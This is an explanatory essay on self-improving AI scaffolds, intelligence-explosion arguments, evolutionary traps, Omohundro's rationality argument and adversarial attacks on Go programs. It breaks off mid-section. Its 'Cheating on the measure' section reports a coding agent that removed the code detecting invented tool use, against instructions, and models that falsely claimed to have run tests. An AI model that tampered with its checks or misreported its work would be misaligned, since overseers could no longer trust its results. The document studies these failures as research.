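Other people soon improved on some of AlphaEvolve's discoveries. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic published a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices that also uses 48 multiplications but does not need complex numbers. AlphaEvolve had raised a known bound from 1.1447 to 1.1584 in a problem about sums and differences of sets of whole numbers. This was still well short of the best possible answer, as Robert Gerbicz showed when he raised the bound to 1.1731 within weeks.

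Google also measured savings in its own computing. A scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve wrote for its data centres recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up a piece of matrix-multiplication code by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. A 23 per cent speed-up removes about a fifth of a program's running time, so this code took up only about 5 per cent of training time, and even a perfect version could have saved no more than that.

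The second saving is a small case of self-improvement, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini. DeepMind's researchers described such gains as moderate and said that each cycle of self-improvement took months.

AlphaEvolve also depends on people for its goals. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how a programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores each candidate before AlphaEvolve begins its search. Writing a good evaluator can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

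### Agents that edit their own scaffolds

AlphaEvolve improves programs other than itself. A coding agent, meaning a language model with a scaffold that lets it read, write and run code, can also work on its own scaffold. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built such a system, the *Darwin Gödel Machine*. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead of proving that they will help.

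The system began with a deliberately simple agent that could run commands and edit files. In each round, an agent from the archive examined a record of its own failures, proposed one general improvement and rewrote its own code to include it. The system discarded any new agent that could no longer edit code. It tested the others on ten tasks, then tested the promising ones on more.

The researchers ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). SWE-bench asks an agent to fix real problems in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages. They also ran versions of the system with one part missing. The table shows the percentage of tasks the best agent solved on the benchmark subsets used during the search.

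| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The full system raised its SWE-bench score by 30 points, compared with 19 when the starting agent made all the changes. Most of the gain therefore did not require the system to become better at improving itself, although the 11-point difference suggests that this helped. The comparison somewhat favours the full system, because its run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the other run cost about $10,000.

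The changes were sensible, ordinary engineering. The agent learned to replace a chosen passage instead of rewriting a whole file, to try again when it had changed only the test files, and to make several attempts and have a model pick the best. The system started from a simple scaffold, and its final agent scored about as well as a leading open-source agent designed by people, which solved 51 per cent of the same SWE-bench tasks.

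The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run, never changed. The improvements also helped a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks in the finished scaffold, compared with 19 per cent in the starting scaffold. The Polyglot scaffold transferred less well, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent.

A scaffold can only draw on abilities that the model has. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026), a fixed model rewrote its own scaffold for several text-based games. Its progress score rose by 39 percentage points in BabyAI, where the player follows simple instructions, and by 33 in Crafter, a survival game. It did not improve in NetHack, a much harder game. The model was too weak to play well with any scaffold it tried, and its failures gave it little information about what to change. Zhou also turned off the model's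 step-by-step reasoning during play, so some of the gains may have come from scaffolds making up for the missing reasoning.

Zhou cites another evaluation that found evolved scaffolds can fit their test tasks too closely and may do no better than simple ways of giving a model more computation when it answers. The comparison with simpler methods is an important control because many evolved scaffolds make several attempts at each task.

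### Choosing a parent by its descendants

The archive lets these systems cross a fitness valley because it keeps poor programs, whereas less fit lineages in nature usually die out. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. A system that always chose the best agent would have abandoned that line, but the Darwin machine gave every archived agent some chance of becoming a parent.

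Still, it chose parents largely by their scores, on the assumption that a better agent would produce better descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants become. An agent might score well because of a trick that leaves little room for further improvement, while a mediocre one might have well-organised code that is easy to build on.

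Their system therefore rates an agent by its whole clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. It estimates what the researchers call clade metaproductivity by pooling their test results:

estimated metaproductivity = tasks the clade has solved / tasks the clade has attempted

Suppose agent A solved 12 of 20 tasks, and its three descendants solved 6, 5 and 7 of 20. Agent B solved only 8, but its three descendants solved 11, 12 and 13. A's own score is higher, at 60 per cent to B's 40. But B's clade, which is B and its descendants, solved 44 of 80 tasks (55 per cent), while A's solved 30 of 80 (37.5 per cent). The Huxley machine would usually develop B's line further.

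For each clade, the system randomly draws a success rate that is plausible given the results so far, then picks the clade with the highest draw. It does this rather than pick the clade with the highest success rate so far because a clade with few results may be better or worse than it looks. The system will therefore sometimes pick a clade that has solved three tasks out of five over one that has solved 65 out of 100, and learn more about the less-tested clade.

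Wang and colleagues reported that their system produced better agents than earlier methods did, using less computing time. The system has a limited kind of foresight, since it can pass over the best current agent to get better ones later. But it estimates an agent's potential from descendants that already exist. Like the bacteria that evolved a highly mutable switch, a clade (an agent and its descendants) is favoured for having produced useful variants in the past, and a newly created agent has no such record.

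The system in *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) tries to judge changes before making them. It trains a predictor on the results of earlier changes and uses the predictions to guide new ones. Each run produced 40 generations of agents, and the researchers tested every agent on the same ten coding tasks. In the median run, agents solved an average of 17 per cent of the tasks without the predictor and 29.5 per cent with it. The share of agents good enough for full testing rose from 5 to 45 per cent.

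A control experiment makes the predictor look less important. When the system revised every proposed change once without any prediction, the average was 29.25 per cent, almost the same as with the predictor alone. Revision and prediction together reached 36.5 per cent, so revision accounted for most of the improvement and prediction added about seven percentage points.

### Learning more from each failure

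Systems of this kind usually show the language model one failure at a time, and a single failure may not reveal its cause. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added two sources of evidence to the Huxley machine's search. The system can show an agent its own attempts at two different tasks and prompt it to identify what went wrong in both. It can also show the agent an attempt at the same task by an agent from another lineage, preferably a successful attempt.

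For example, suppose a task needs ten parts of the scaffold, and one of them is faulty. If an agent fails the task and the model picks a part to repair at random, its chance of picking the faulty one is one in ten. If the agent fails a second task for the same reason, and the two tasks share only three parts, the chance rises to one in three. Liu and colleagues proved a general version of this result, but only for a simplified setting in which the comparisons are reliable and each part is either right or wrong.

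They then compared their system with the Huxley machine, giving each 200 task evaluations and 24 rounds of modification. Both systems used a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and started from the same agent. The SWE-bench and Polyglot tests used subsets of about 60 tasks. For the last two rows of the table, they took the agents evolved on Polyglot and tested them on benchmarks that neither system had used in its search.

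| Tasks solved (per cent) | Starting agent | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| Polyglot | 50.8 | 77.9 | 93.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7 | 43.3 | 55.0 |

The five-point lead on SWE-bench Verified amounts to three tasks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford few repeated runs. Removing the comparisons between lineages reduced the Polyglot score to 74.6 per cent, below the Huxley machine's, even though this version still made comparisons between tasks. Differences of a few points between single runs may therefore mean little. The 15-point lead on Polyglot and the gains on the unused benchmarks are better evidence that the extra comparisons helped.

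Comparing lineages also lets an agent study a successful method from a distant branch and write its own version. Dawkins's bats could not borrow in this way, because sexual reproduction combines genes only within a species and without regard to what the genes do.

The table also shows how much the scores depend on the model. With Qwen, the starting agent solved 68 per cent of its SWE-bench tasks before any evolution, whereas the Darwin machine's best agent, using a model from 2024, had reached 50 per cent after two weeks. The tasks and starting scaffolds differed, but a better model seems to have helped more than the whole evolutionary search.

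### Cheating on the measure

All these systems keep whatever scores well, so a flawed scoring method can produce flawed agents. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they used the Darwin machine to fix a defect in its own agents. The language model sometimes falsely reported using a tool, for example by writing that it had run a set of tests and all had passed, when it had run none.

To detect this, the researchers made the program record markers whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had invented the tool use. One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so invented tool use could no longer be detected. Another agent reached 1.67 legitimately, partly by deleting invented tool use from its output.

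The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents, and they found that cheating was more common when they left it visible. They caught this case because the archive keeps every change for people to inspect. The cheating happened for the same reason that Thompson's evolved circuit relied on quirks of one chip, which is that the score did not penalise it. A language model that can read and edit its own scaffold can reach such a solution more directly, by disabling part of the test.

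One response is to improve the test along with the agents. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that evolves coding agents together with an AI reviewer that grades their work. The reviewer stays fixed for a period, so all agents face the same standard. After that, a new reviewer can replace it only if it does better on proposed code changes that public projects have already accepted or rejected. If a new reviewer takes over, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one, because scores from different reviewers are not comparable.

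On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the researchers compared this system with a version of the Huxley machine whose evaluation never changed. Both used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. During the search, the model used low reasoning effort to attempt tasks and high effort to rewrite the scaffolds. The table gives the percentage of unseen tasks solved at each setting.

| Reasoning effort | Ordinary scaffold | Fixed evaluation | Evolving reviewer |
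|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8 | 75.0 | 82.1 |
| Medium | 76.8 | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| High | 83.0 | 82.1 | 85.7 |

The percentages are consistent with 112 graded attempts per setting. If so, the evolving reviewer led fixed evaluation by eight attempts at low effort, and luck could explain much of that lead. The benefit over an ordinary scaffold also shrinks from 13 points at low effort to less than 3 at high effort. Raising the ordinary scaffold from low to high effort gained 14 points, slightly more than the search gained at low effort.

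Evolving evaluators may be more useful where no automatic test exists. Iacob and colleagues also evolved agents that write scientific papers. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of the papers from their best writer and 21.8 per cent of those from the fixed-evaluation system. One of the reviewers came from their own system, but their writer still leads when that reviewer is excluded. No human judged the papers, and acceptance by AI reviewers is a doubtful measure of quality. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluation system accepted AI-written papers between 1.4 and 1.9 times as often as human ones.

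The researchers corrected that bias by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted. The resulting reviewer treated AI-written and human-written papers about equally, and still agreed with the real decisions on the human-written ones 80 per cent of the time. This worked because the researchers had noticed the bias and had human decisions to check against. An evolving reviewer can correct faults that its test exposes, but the test can also have faults.

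### Changing the improver and the model

In the Darwin machine, an agent could edit its own code but not the procedure that turned its failures into proposals for improvement. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes that procedure editable too and extends the method beyond coding. Making the procedure editable matters because getting better at a task doesn't always make an agent better at improving itself. An agent that learns to program better can probably also reprogram itself better, but one that learns to write better poems may not.

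A system can go further and change the model's parameters. In 2025, Adam Zweiger and colleagues reported on a model that writes its own training examples. After reading a passage, the model wrote notes about it and trained on them, and a second process rewarded the kinds of notes that helped most. The model could then answer 47 per cent of questions about a passage without seeing it again, compared with about 33 per cent when it trained on the passage alone. But as it trained on more passages, it forgot earlier ones.

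Changing the model's parameters could in principle remove the limit that a fixed model places on a scaffold. Such a change is also harder to test, because one update can affect everything the model does, and harder to inspect, because nobody can read a list of parameters the way a programmer reads code. In Zweiger's system, people also chose the network, the training method and the reward.

### What a leading laboratory reports

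The largest AI companies have far more computing power than these academic projects, and they use their current models to help build the next ones. The companies' own reports are the main evidence of how much this helps.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests how much Claude can speed up code that trains a small language model. According to the company's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the average speed-up rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in about a year. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. It also reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's own software in May 2026.

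The 52-fold figure comes from a test whose starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so it does not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster. Engineers have already worked hard on the code behind commercial models, and AlphaEvolve's work on such code at Google shortened training by only 1 per cent.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a change in how they rate it could affect the trend. The share is also a poor measure of the work's value, since AI may take over the easiest tasks first.

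Anthropic has also looked for a more direct sign, a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, and has not found one. This is compatible with the other figures. Suppose writing code takes half of a research project's time, and the rest is spent choosing experiments, waiting for results and interpreting them. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the project would finish only twice as fast.

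### Do the gains compound?

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in 2008 whether a self-improving AI could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky treated this as a question about the returns on reinvested thinking, meaning how much further improvement each improvement makes possible when a system uses its intelligence to become more intelligent.

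Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. Let *k* be the further improvement that each unit of improvement leads to. If *k* is 0.5, a first gain of 10 per cent leads to another 5, then 2.5, and so on, for a total approaching 20 per cent. If *k* stays above 1, each gain is larger than the last and growth continues until something else limits it. He thought human evolution was evidence for high returns, because brains had kept improving with no sign that each step needed vastly more selection than the one before.

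Hanson expected improvement to be more gradual and more widely shared. He thought that most progress comes from many small innovations made in different places, and that few insights improve everything at once. A self-improving project would still depend on the innovations of others, who would also be improving, so it would be unlikely to get far ahead of them.

The Darwin machine shows that *k* can be greater than zero. About 51 per cent of the agents it produced could still edit code properly, compared with 32.5 per cent when the starting agent made all the changes, so it had become better at producing working successors. If we very loosely treat the SWE-bench scores as a chain of this kind, the 19 points gained with a fixed modifying agent are the direct improvement and the full 30 points are the total, so 19/(1 − *k*) = 30 and *k* is about 0.37. This number is only an illustration, because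 percentage points are a crude unit, the two runs cost different amounts and a longer run might have gained more. But it fits the general pattern for scaffolds, in which gains lead to further gains and then level off. In the DeepSWE experiment, for example, the system with fixed evaluation stopped finding better agents partway through its run.

Improvements to training code have fed back even less so far. Saving 1 per cent of Gemini's training time is tiny compared with the improvements people made to training methods, which halved the computation needed about every eight months.

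The evidence also supports Hanson's view that improvements spread. Other groups built open versions of AlphaEvolve within months of its announcement. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. The Mendel machine ran on a freely available model and eight graphics processors. No group has yet used a self-improving scaffold to gain a lead that others could not soon match.

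These results are compatible with Yudkowsky's view, because he was writing about systems that could redesign themselves much more thoroughly. The effect of automation can also stay small for a long time and then grow quickly. If AI did 26 per cent of research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. At 50 per cent it would be twice as fast, at 90 per cent ten times and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Hanson could reply that the last few per cent may be the hardest to automate, and that experiments still take time and computing power. Both men's views would predict no doubling at Anthropic at this stage.

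## Why are evolved creatures exploitable, and would a self-modifying agent be?

A system that can change itself might remove its own weaknesses as well as work faster. Omohundro predicted that self-improving machines would do this, and contrasted them with a bird that attacked its reflection for a month. The bird had an exploitable trait, a disposition that harms its bearer when another agent or an unusual situation triggers it. Biologists have studied many such traits and can often explain why some persist while others disappear.

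### Cues that used to be reliable

Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's yellow bill. In experiments published in 1950, Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck offered chicks a thin red rod with three white bands, and the chicks pecked at it more often than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus because it triggers a stronger response than the natural object does. Tinbergen also described an oystercatcher, a wading bird, that tried to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of its own.

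Animals rely on cues like these because they cannot directly observe what matters to their fitness, such as whether an egg will hatch. Suppose one oystercatcher prefers the largest egg it can find, while another prefers larger eggs only up to the size of the largest real one. The two birds behave identically in natural nests, so selection does not favour the second preference over the first. If undersized eggs often fail to hatch and oversized ones never occur, the preference may even lean towards eggs that are too big, since erring in that direction does no harm.

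Adding something new to the environment can misdirect an animal's mating behaviour, as happened with the Australian jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli*. Gwynne and Rentz reported in 1983 that males were trying to mate with brown beer bottles left by the roadside. The bottles were shiny, similar in colour to a female's wing cases, and had rows of small bumps near the base that reflected light much as her wing cases do. The males did not leave by themselves, and ants attacked one while it was on a bottle. A wine bottle of a different brown, without the bumps, attracted no beetles.

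In 2002 Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman described cases like this as evolutionary traps, in which an animal relies on a cue that once led to good choices but leads to bad ones after people rapidly change the environment. Robertson, Rehage and Sih developed the theory in 2013, proposing that a trap can arise when something harmful gives off a stronger cue than before, when a familiar option becomes worse while its cue stays the same, or when both happen together. Mayflies, for example, find water by the polarised light it reflects. A dry asphalt road can reflect more strongly polarised light than a stream, so mayflies lay their eggs on the road, where the eggs die.

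A trap does the most damage when animals prefer the bad option. If mayflies couldn't tell roads from streams, and the two were equally common, about half would still choose a stream. If they prefer roads, most may go to a road even when a stream is close by.

Evolution can sometimes get a species out of a trap. Cane toads, which people brought to Australia in 1935, look like food to a snake but are poisonous. Phillips and Shine reported in 2006 that red-bellied black snakes from areas with toads had become more resistant to the poison and less willing to eat toads, in fewer than 23 generations. The snakes did not seem to have learned to avoid toads, because the researchers could not teach snakes from toad-free areas to do so. The toads were deadly and common, and some snakes were presumably already more cautious than others, so selection could favour the cautious ones. Selection is much weaker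 against beetles that waste time on bottles.

### Why some cuckoo hosts defend themselves

Cuckoos adapt to the birds they exploit, unlike the beer bottles that attract beetles. A common cuckoo lays its egg in another species' nest, often a reed warbler's. The cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs and chicks out, and the host parents keep feeding it until it is several times their size.

Reed warblers decide how much food to bring partly by how much open mouth they see in the nest and partly by how much begging they hear. A cuckoo chick shows less open mouth than a whole brood, but it makes up for this by calling so fast that it sounds like many chicks. Davies, Kilner and Noble tested this in 1998 by putting a single blackbird chick, about the size of a cuckoo, in reed warblers' nests. The warblers brought it more food when a loudspeaker beside the nest played a cuckoo's begging calls. In Japan,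 the chick of another cuckoo species has patches of bare skin on its wings that look like extra mouths, and the foster parents sometimes try to feed the patches.

These hosts are losing whole broods, so one might expect selection to have ended the deception long ago. Many hosts do throw out eggs that look strange. But a bird that does this will sometimes throw out one of its own. Suppose that a reed warbler has four eggs, one of which looks slightly odd. If it is a cuckoo's egg, throwing it out saves the other three. If it is the warbler's own, throwing it out loses one. With a probability *p* that the egg is a cuckoo's, the warbler gains on average by throwing it out only if:

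3*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/4

When cuckoos are rare and their eggs closely resemble the host's, the host does best to keep an odd-looking egg, even though it will sometimes raise a cuckoo. Davies, Brooke and Kacelnik reached a similar conclusion in 1996 with a more detailed model. Reed warblers also reject more eggs after seeing a cuckoo at the nest, which is the right response if seeing one means the nest is more likely to contain a cuckoo's egg.

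More puzzlingly, birds that can recognise a strange egg will feed a chick that looks nothing like their own. Arnon Lotem offered an explanation in 1993. A host has to learn what its young look like, and the simplest way is to remember its first brood. This usually works with eggs, because some of the host's own are in the nest beside the cuckoo's. But a cuckoo chick is usually alone by the time the host sees it. Learning to recognise chicks can therefore do more harm than accepting them all, because a host that learned from a cuckoo chick would accept cuckoos and reject its own chicks for the rest of its life, whereas a host that accepts every chick loses only the broods that cuckoos take.

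Birds can evolve a defence that avoids this danger. Superb fairy-wrens in Australia abandon about 40 per cent of the nests in which a Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo has hatched, partly because they treat a lone chick as suspicious. They occasionally abandon a lone chick of their own by mistake.

Dunnocks, by contrast, accept cuckoo eggs that look nothing like their own plain blue ones. This may be evolutionary lag, since cuckoos lay in only about one dunnock nest in fifty and a gene for rejecting their eggs would spread slowly. More time would not necessarily stop reed warblers from accepting well-copied eggs, because accepting them may be the best rule for reproductive success in a bird that cannot see what is inside an egg.

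### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro thought that a machine able to examine itself could do better. Omohundro, in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, gave an argument with four main steps:

1. Whatever a system wants, it needs resources to get it: space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy in a form that can do work.
2. Some dispositions are vulnerabilities, which use up these resources without any benefit from the system's own point of view.
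3. A system that can inspect and change itself has an incentive to remove a vulnerability before anything exploits it.
4. A system with no vulnerabilities must behave like the rational agent of economics, which maximises expected utility.

A utility function gives every outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each outcome is. Suppose a driver wants only to arrive early. One road takes 30 minutes with a probability of 0.7 and 90 minutes with a probability of 0.3, which averages 48 minutes. Another always takes 45 minutes. The driver should take the second road, although the first is usually quicker.

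Omohundro's simplest vulnerability is a circular preference. He imagined someone who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, rather be in Berkeley than San Francisco, and rather be in Palo Alto than Berkeley. This person could waste time and petrol driving in circles without anyone else being involved. A trader could also take advantage. Suppose that the person has $100 and a flat in Palo Alto, and that the trader offers to exchange flats for a fee of $1:

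- The person exchanges Palo Alto for San Francisco and has $99.
- The person exchanges San Francisco for Berkeley and has $98.
- The person exchanges Berkeley for Palo Alto and has $97.

The person now has the original flat and $3 less. After 33 rounds, $1 is left. Philosophers call this a money pump. It cannot work on someone whose utility function gives each city a fixed number, because if Berkeley's number is higher than San Francisco's, and San Francisco's is higher than Palo Alto's, then Berkeley's is higher than Palo Alto's.

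The pump works on someone who considers each exchange separately. A person who foresaw all three could refuse the first. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in 2000 that a persistent trader can also exploit people who look ahead, but only if they reason about the later offers in a particular way.

Inconsistent beliefs can also be exploited. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60 per cent chance of no rain. This person would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it does not. The two tickets together cost $1.20 and pay $1, so the person loses 20 cents whatever the weather. Omohundro calls such a set of bets a Dutch bet, and most philosophers call it a Dutch book.

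John von Neumann and others had already derived expected utility from lists of axioms that a rational agent should obey. Omohundro recast the axioms as ways to avoid losses. A machine might not accept an axiom, but a machine with any goal has a reason not to waste the resources it needs to achieve that goal.

In a later lecture, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro also explained why evolution and markets leave some irrationality in place. Rivals have an incentive to find and exploit an agent's irrational habits, which pushes the agent to improve, but only on the weaknesses that rivals are exploiting at the time. Even this may be too optimistic, because cuckoos are exploiting reed warblers now and some of the warblers' weaknesses remain.

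The second step of the argument defines a loss by the system's own values, so a system could remove every vulnerability and still disappoint its designer. In his lecture, Omohundro describes a chess machine that keeps a count of its wins. If its goal is to maximise that count, it can increase the number without playing. The designer would call this a fault, but the machine has lost nothing it values and has no incentive to change.

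### Must an unexploitable agent maximise expected utility?

Philosophers have disputed the fourth step most. Expected utility requires complete preferences, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Many people's preferences are incomplete. Someone may be unable to choose between a week by the sea and a week in the mountains, and still be unable to choose if the seaside week comes with $50. They are not indifferent, because if they were, the $50 would make them prefer the seaside week.

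In the 2019 essay "Why Subagents?", John Wentworth argued that an agent with incomplete preferences can still avoid exploitation by acting like a committee in which every member has a utility function and a veto. The committee accepts a trade only if at least one member gains and none loses. No series of such trades can return it to where it started with less money, because that would leave at least one member worse off, and that member would have vetoed a trade on the way. But the committee has no single utility function, so it may keep whichever it starts with, the seaside holiday or the mountain holiday.

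Elliott Thornley went further in "There are no coherence theorems" (2023), arguing that the theorems cited by writers on AI do not show that agents must maximise expected utility or else accept avoidable losses, though those writers often say they do. Von Neumann's theorem, for example, shows that an agent that obeys the axioms acts as if it had a utility function, but it does not imply that an agent that breaks them will lose anything.

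An agent with incomplete preferences can still lose money if it has no memory. It might exchange the seaside holiday with $50 for the mountain holiday, since it prefers neither, and then exchange the mountain holiday for the seaside holiday without the $50. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option if it has already turned down one it prefers. The agent would then refuse the second exchange because it had already given up the same holiday with $50, so it would avoid the loss without having to complete its preferences.

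Wentworth and David Lorell replied in the same year with "Why Not Subagents?". Suppose a two-member committee expects two offers. The first would give one member 3 units of value and take 1 from the other, and the second would do the reverse. If each member vetoes the offer that harms it, neither gains anything. If they agree in advance to accept both, each gains 2. Wentworth and Lorell argued that such agreements would gradually settle how the committee weighs one member's interests against the other's, until it acted as if it had a single utility function.

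This is a good reason to expect some agents to complete their preferences, but it concerns missed gains rather than exploitation. It also requires an agent that can foresee the offers, bind its future choices and treat its different values like members of a group bargaining with each other. Sami Petersen, also in 2023, formalised Thornley's rule and argued that an agent following it need not end up with complete preferences.

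Another axiom, continuity, lacks a proper money pump of its own. An agent violates it if, for example, it would pay a fixed fee to avoid any risk of a terrible outcome, however tiny the risk. That may be unwise, but the agent gets something it values for the fee, so it isn't certain to lose. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who examined these arguments axiom by axiom in 2022, could offer only this weaker kind of argument for continuity.

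The argument's conclusion may also be of little use for predicting behaviour. Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches maximises utility if its utility function gives twitching the highest value. Even the driver who circles between three cities might value being in each city at a particular hour. To predict what an agent will do, we need to know something about what it wants, and we can't learn that just from knowing that it can't be money-pumped.

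### Is it worth removing every vulnerability?

Omohundro himself qualified the third step. In *AGI-08 Talk*, he said that a self-improving system would have an incentive to eliminate all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) likewise describes systems that strive to approximate rational behaviour. How close they would come depends on the resources needed to find and repair each fault.

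Looking for circular preferences one pair at a time soon becomes impractical. If options differ in 30 yes-or-no features, there are about a billion options and 6 × 10¹⁷ pairs of them. A machine that compared a billion pairs per second would need about 18 years. It could avoid the search by giving every option a score and always choosing the highest, since scores cannot form a circle. But the scores may be wrong, and wrong scores are much harder to find than circular preferences. There is also no general method that can decide every question about what a program will do.

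Some faults are also too small to be worth repairing. If a circular preference is likely to lose an agent $3 a year, and finding it would cost $1,000 in computing, the agent should leave it alone. The reed warbler faces much the same trade-off. The repair may be worthwhile for software that runs in a million copies, because one repair protects them all. But anyone who discovers a weakness in one copy can use it against all the others.

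Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed Omohundro's prediction in 2014, as part of a study of famous forecasts about AI. They divided it into a weak claim, that an AI of an ordinary design could develop the drives he described, and a strong claim, that it very probably would. They thought the weak claim almost certainly true, because each step would help the AI to achieve its existing goal. The strong claim needs further assumptions, and they gave several reasons to doubt these:

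- People are exploitable in theory, but they rarely lose money to the same trick again and again. An AI that was equally careful would be under little pressure to become fully rational.
- An agent that rewrites its goals as a utility function may leave something out and then sacrifice it for tiny gains elsewhere. If it does not understand itself well, it may decide that the change is too dangerous.
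- The pressure is strongest when rivals are looking for weaknesses. Agents in a stable group might all agree not to press every advantage.

They still considered the model useful as a simplified account to compare with real cases, much as economists use supply and demand curves. This seems fair, since an agent has most reason to remove the weaknesses that are large, common and easy to find, and much less reason to remove the rest.

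The argument also assumes that the system can already notice its faults and care about them. The essay *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* expresses doubt that every AI would reach that level. For instance, a program that learns only to label pictures may never form any view about its own design.

### Superhuman programs that lost to weak players

Nobody has built the agent that Omohundro described, but researchers have tested whether training and great skill remove weaknesses. One test used the board game Go, in which players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. Go seemed suitable because the strongest programs learn by playing against themselves millions of times, so any mistake that their opponent can exploit should lead to a defeat and then a correction.

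In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters.

The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules in use the adversary was then ahead. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, or looking ahead. Its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and trained another adversary. This one let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then captured the ring, because KataGo did not recognise that it was in danger.

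The new adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level. It won 72 per cent even when KataGo considered ten million positions for each move, so looking further ahead did not remove the weakness. But amateurs could easily beat the adversary because it was bad at ordinary Go. Human experts also learned the ring trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

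Self-play had corrected only the mistakes that came up in self-play, just as selection corrects only the faults that reduce some organism's reproduction. KataGo lost because some of its estimates of its chance of winning were badly wrong. Its preferences were not circular, because its network gives each position a single estimate, and a ranking by one number cannot be circular. An agent can therefore be safe from every money pump and still lose to a poor player who knows which of its beliefs are false.

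Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. The first was already in use, as KataGo's developer had begun to include hand-written examples of the ring trick in its training. For the second, the researchers trained a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, with a stronger adversary in each. For the third, they built a program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the fault lay in KataGo's design. They trained fresh adversaries against each program. The table shows how often these adversaries won and how many positions the defending program searched per move.

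| Defending program | Positions searched | Adversary's wins (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on examples | 512 | 91 |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more examples | 65,536 | 56 |
| KataGo after nine rounds, new adversary | 512 | 81 |
| KataGo after nine rounds, final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42 |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78 |

The adversary in the first row found a new trick that made KataGo give away two stones for no good reason. The other adversaries all used versions of the ring. The repaired programs rarely lost to the adversaries they had trained against, but a ring of a different size or with a different arrangement of stones inside could still fool them. The programs seem to have learned the particular shapes rather than the general idea, which a human beginner can learn from a short explanation.

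The repairs helped somewhat. The new adversary in the third row stopped improving during training, and it won only 4 per cent of games when the program searched 4,096 positions. Tseng and colleagues concluded that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. This is evidence about Omohundro's third step, because it suggests that a self-repairing system could need more computing power to find its weaknesses than to remove them.

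### Does greater ability make later systems robust?

Researchers have since asked whether more capable AI systems become harder to fool without special effort. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found some improvement in image-recognition models. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the share of successful attacks fell with the number of parameters:

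successful attacks (per cent) = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(parameters)

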